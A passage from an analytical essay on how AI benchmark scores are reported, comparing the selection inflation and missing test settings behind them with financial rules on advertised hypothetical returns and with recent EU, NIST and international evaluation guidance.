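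A paper that tests an old model may still reach a conclusion that holds for new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies. They had expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to be further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference.

They do illustrate how missing settings might add up. If nine choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, all nine together preserve only 63% (0.95⁹). They apply the same reasoning to SWE-bench Verified and reduce a score of 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the nine steps in that calculation are estimates from other comparisons, and the three measured steps also involve a switch to an older model, so the 9.9% is not a measured score.

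### Investment returns that nobody earned

Finance has had rules on advertised performance for decades. In the United States, investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must follow its marketing rule, which took effect in May 2021. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) justifies regulating these advertisements on the grounds that the adviser wants to attract investors and controls what the advertisement contains and when it appears. An AI developer that publishes its own benchmark table has the same conflict of interest.

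The rule has special conditions for "hypothetical performance", which Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, summarises as results that no portfolio of the adviser actually achieved. Backtests fall under this definition, as do model portfolios and projected returns. An adviser may advertise them if it

1. has policies to ensure that the results are relevant to the finances and goals of the intended audience,
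2. gives that audience enough information to understand the criteria and assumptions behind the calculation, and
3. gives it enough information to understand the risks and limits of relying on such results.

The SEC has enforced the first condition. National Law Review describes a case in which it charged five advisory firms, including GeaSphere and Bradesco Global Advisors, with showing hypothetical performance on their public websites without the required policies. A firm can break this condition even if its backtest is accurate, because the general public is too broad an audience, and the SEC says that showing such results to everyone is generally not allowed.

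Other parts of the rule limit selective reporting. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Modernized Investment Adviser Marketing Rule Governing Advertisements and Solicitation* (2020) lists a ban on including or excluding results in a way that isn't fair and balanced. An adviser that advertises the return on part of a portfolio must also provide the return on the whole, or offer to provide it promptly. Advertised returns must include a figure after fees. ACA Group's *The SEC Clarifies Marketing Rule* explains that advisers may subtract either the fees clients actually paid or a model fee.

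None of these conditions specifically requires an adviser to reveal how many strategies it tried before choosing the one in the advertisement. An adviser could describe a backtest's assumptions in detail and still leave the reader unable to estimate how much of the return is due to overfitting. The ban on unfair selection might cover an extreme case, but it gives readers no number to put into a formula.

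Brokers have a separate regulator, FINRA, whose rules are still changing. According to Morgan Lewis' *Unfinished Business* (2026), FINRA's latest proposal on projected returns would also bar brokers from showing them to a general retail audience, but it drops an earlier proposed requirement that brokers prominently disclose that the returns are hypothetical.

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which the CFA Institute maintains, deal more directly with missing results. They are voluntary, but a firm can't claim to comply unless it follows all the requirements that apply to it. A compliant firm must put every actual, fee-paying portfolio that it manages at its own discretion into at least one "composite", a group of portfolios with a similar strategy, so it can't leave out accounts that did badly. Composites contain only real assets, and the firm may not extend a real record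 by joining a simulated one to it.

### Guidance for AI tests

No close equivalent of the SEC's rule covers advertised AI benchmark scores. The most demanding document on elicitation in AI is the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers must also minimise under-elicitation by matching the methods realistic attackers could use and the tools and scaffolds the developers expect in normal use. But developers report their results to the EU's AI Office, and a deployer may see only a summary or nothing. Because the code concerns severe risks, it also doesn't cover how developers present a coding score on a product page.

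In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. The comment period ended in March.

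*Best Practice* (2026) is a July guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It still refers to NIST's January draft and adds more detail on elicitation. It recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why they chose the final one. They should also report the reasoning effort, the company that served the model and whether safeguards were on. Such a record is close to the complete record of trials that finance researchers want but rarely get.

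The guide tells evaluators to split a benchmark into a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls mixing tuning and final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The split removes selection inflation but makes the final score on a small benchmark much less precise. GPQA-Diamond would have only 40 to 59 questions left for the final score. At 77% accuracy, the standard error would rise from 3.0 points to between 5.5 and 6.7.

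By comparison, choosing the best of ten configurations on all 198 questions inflated the score by only 2.6 points in the earlier GPQA-Diamond example. An evaluator that is only choosing among finished configurations may do better to use every question and report how many configurations it tried. An evaluator that rewrites its prompts after reading the model's mistakes still needs the split, because there is no simple way to correct for that rewriting. The Network treats the percentages as a starting point and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

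The guide advises evaluators to check that results on the exploration questions roughly match the developer's score, in order to catch faults in how a company serves a model. This check is unlikely to work as written, because the guide suggests using only two to five such questions. With five questions, a model whose accuracy has dropped from 80% to 60% would still get at least four right about a third of the time.

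The guide's scope is a bigger weakness. It is for outside evaluators, although Reuel and colleagues found larger gaps in developers' records. It also leaves tests of agents, where the budget matters most, mostly to other documents.

Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a shorter checklist for academic papers, VERSIO-AI, which is now at version 1.2 and has 13 items. The three most important are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. The two estimate that reporting these items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences. The checklist is still a proposal, and they have invited comments.

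Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of forms that people have to fill in by hand, since few researchers have adopted earlier ones. Their own system fills in as many of its 28 fields as it can from existing records and shows readers which ones are empty. If the temperature is missing, for example, it shows non-specialists a plain statement that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. None of this requires anyone's cooperation, but the system can't recover a budget that a developer never published.

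### Which finance rules carry over

The number of trials would be the most useful addition to disclosures, even though the SEC doesn't require it. If a developer reports 80% on a 500-task benchmark after trying 20 equally good configurations whose results have a correlation of 0.7, the formula for correlated trials gives an expected inflation of about 1.9 points. A reader who knows the number of trials can make that correction and, if the developer also reports the median score, see how unusual the winning configuration was.

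The SEC's separation of hypothetical from actual results needs some adjustment for AI, because a benchmark score comes from a real run, unlike a simulated backtest. The nearest equivalent to a hypothetical result is a score from a model or setting that no customer can buy, such as Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick or OpenAI's preview of o3. A rule for AI could require developers to label such scores and to publish the released model's score beside them once it is available. Anthropic already does part of this by marking some of its scores "without safeguards".

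The financial practice of showing results after costs applies only loosely to AI. Fees and investment returns are both amounts of money, so an adviser can subtract one from the other. An AI developer can't subtract dollars from a score in percentage points, so it would have to print the cost per task next to the score. A developer pays less than its customers to run its own model, but it could calculate what the same tokens would cost at list price, much as SEC staff accept advisers' use of model (hypothetical) fees. One score and one price would still describe only one setting, which is why some researchers prefer a curve of scores against computation.

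The rule on partial portfolios would need almost no changes to fit AI. A developer that leaves out some of a benchmark's tasks could add one line beside its score giving the lowest and highest scores possible on the full set.

The SEC's limits on the audience would not suit AI benchmark scores. Keeping the scores off public websites would deprive researchers and risk assessors of information, and deployers, unlike investors, can often check a result by running the test themselves.

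GIPS may be the more realistic model for enforcement. A voluntary standard can matter without a regulator if large customers refuse to consider suppliers that don't comply. Before looking at any score, a government department or bank that buys AI services could require suppliers to disclose the token limit, the number of attempts and the number of configurations tried.

### Objections to disclosure

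Developers have a fair claim to keep their scaffold code private as a trade secret, since a company may spend months on a scaffold and a competitor can copy a good prompt in minutes. That claim is much weaker for the test budget, because the token limit, effort setting and number of attempts reveal something about costs but very little about how the scaffold works. A developer can also state that a score depends on a private scaffold, so that customers know they may not match it.

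The records that Qin and Tong want are harder to publish. Full transcripts would let rivals study how a model works through tasks, and they could expose questions that the benchmark's creators need to keep secret. Once the questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores meaningless. An outside auditor could keep the transcripts confidential, but deployers would then have to trust the auditor.

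Disclosure can also help people who want to misuse a model. If a developer explains exactly how it got the best performance on a hacking test, attackers can follow the same method. The amount of computation is less sensitive, so a developer could publish the score, the computing budget and whether performance was still rising when the test stopped, and give the prompts and tools only to government testers. Publishing the budget could show attackers that spending more may improve their results, but that is already widely known. Leaving it out would mainly hurt defenders, who need to know how expensive an attack would be.

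Reporting test settings costs almost nothing, because test software already stores them and the evaluator only has to copy them into a report. Disclosure that requires new measurements, such as running a model at five effort levels or repeating a test on the version that customers receive, can cost thousands of dollars. Universities can also report their settings for free, but they have to pay for access to the newest models. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders should cover this expense, but they don't estimate how much that would narrow the gap.

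The number of trials is hard to define. A developer may run a benchmark hundreds of times during training, on different versions of the model, while several teams change the prompts. It could truthfully report three trials or three thousand, depending on what it counts as a trial.

A rough count of configurations is enough when a developer chooses among finished ones. In the example with 500 tasks, choosing among 20 configurations inflates the score by about 1.9 points, among 200 by 2.7 and among 2,000 by 3.4, so miscounting by a factor of ten misleads readers by less than a point. The count is much less informative when a team tunes a scaffold one change at a time. A final test on unused questions is then more useful than any count, and so is preregistration, in which the evaluator fixes the experiments and the form of the report before getting access to the model.

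A developer that reports running 200 trials looks worse than a rival that doesn't report a number, even if the rival ran 2,000. Voluntary disclosure will therefore tend to put honest companies at a disadvantage unless buyers or leaderboards treat a missing number as a bad sign.

Reuel and colleagues warn that readers may mistake a complete disclosure form for a good test. For example, a developer can document every setting of a benchmark even if its answers were in the model's training data.
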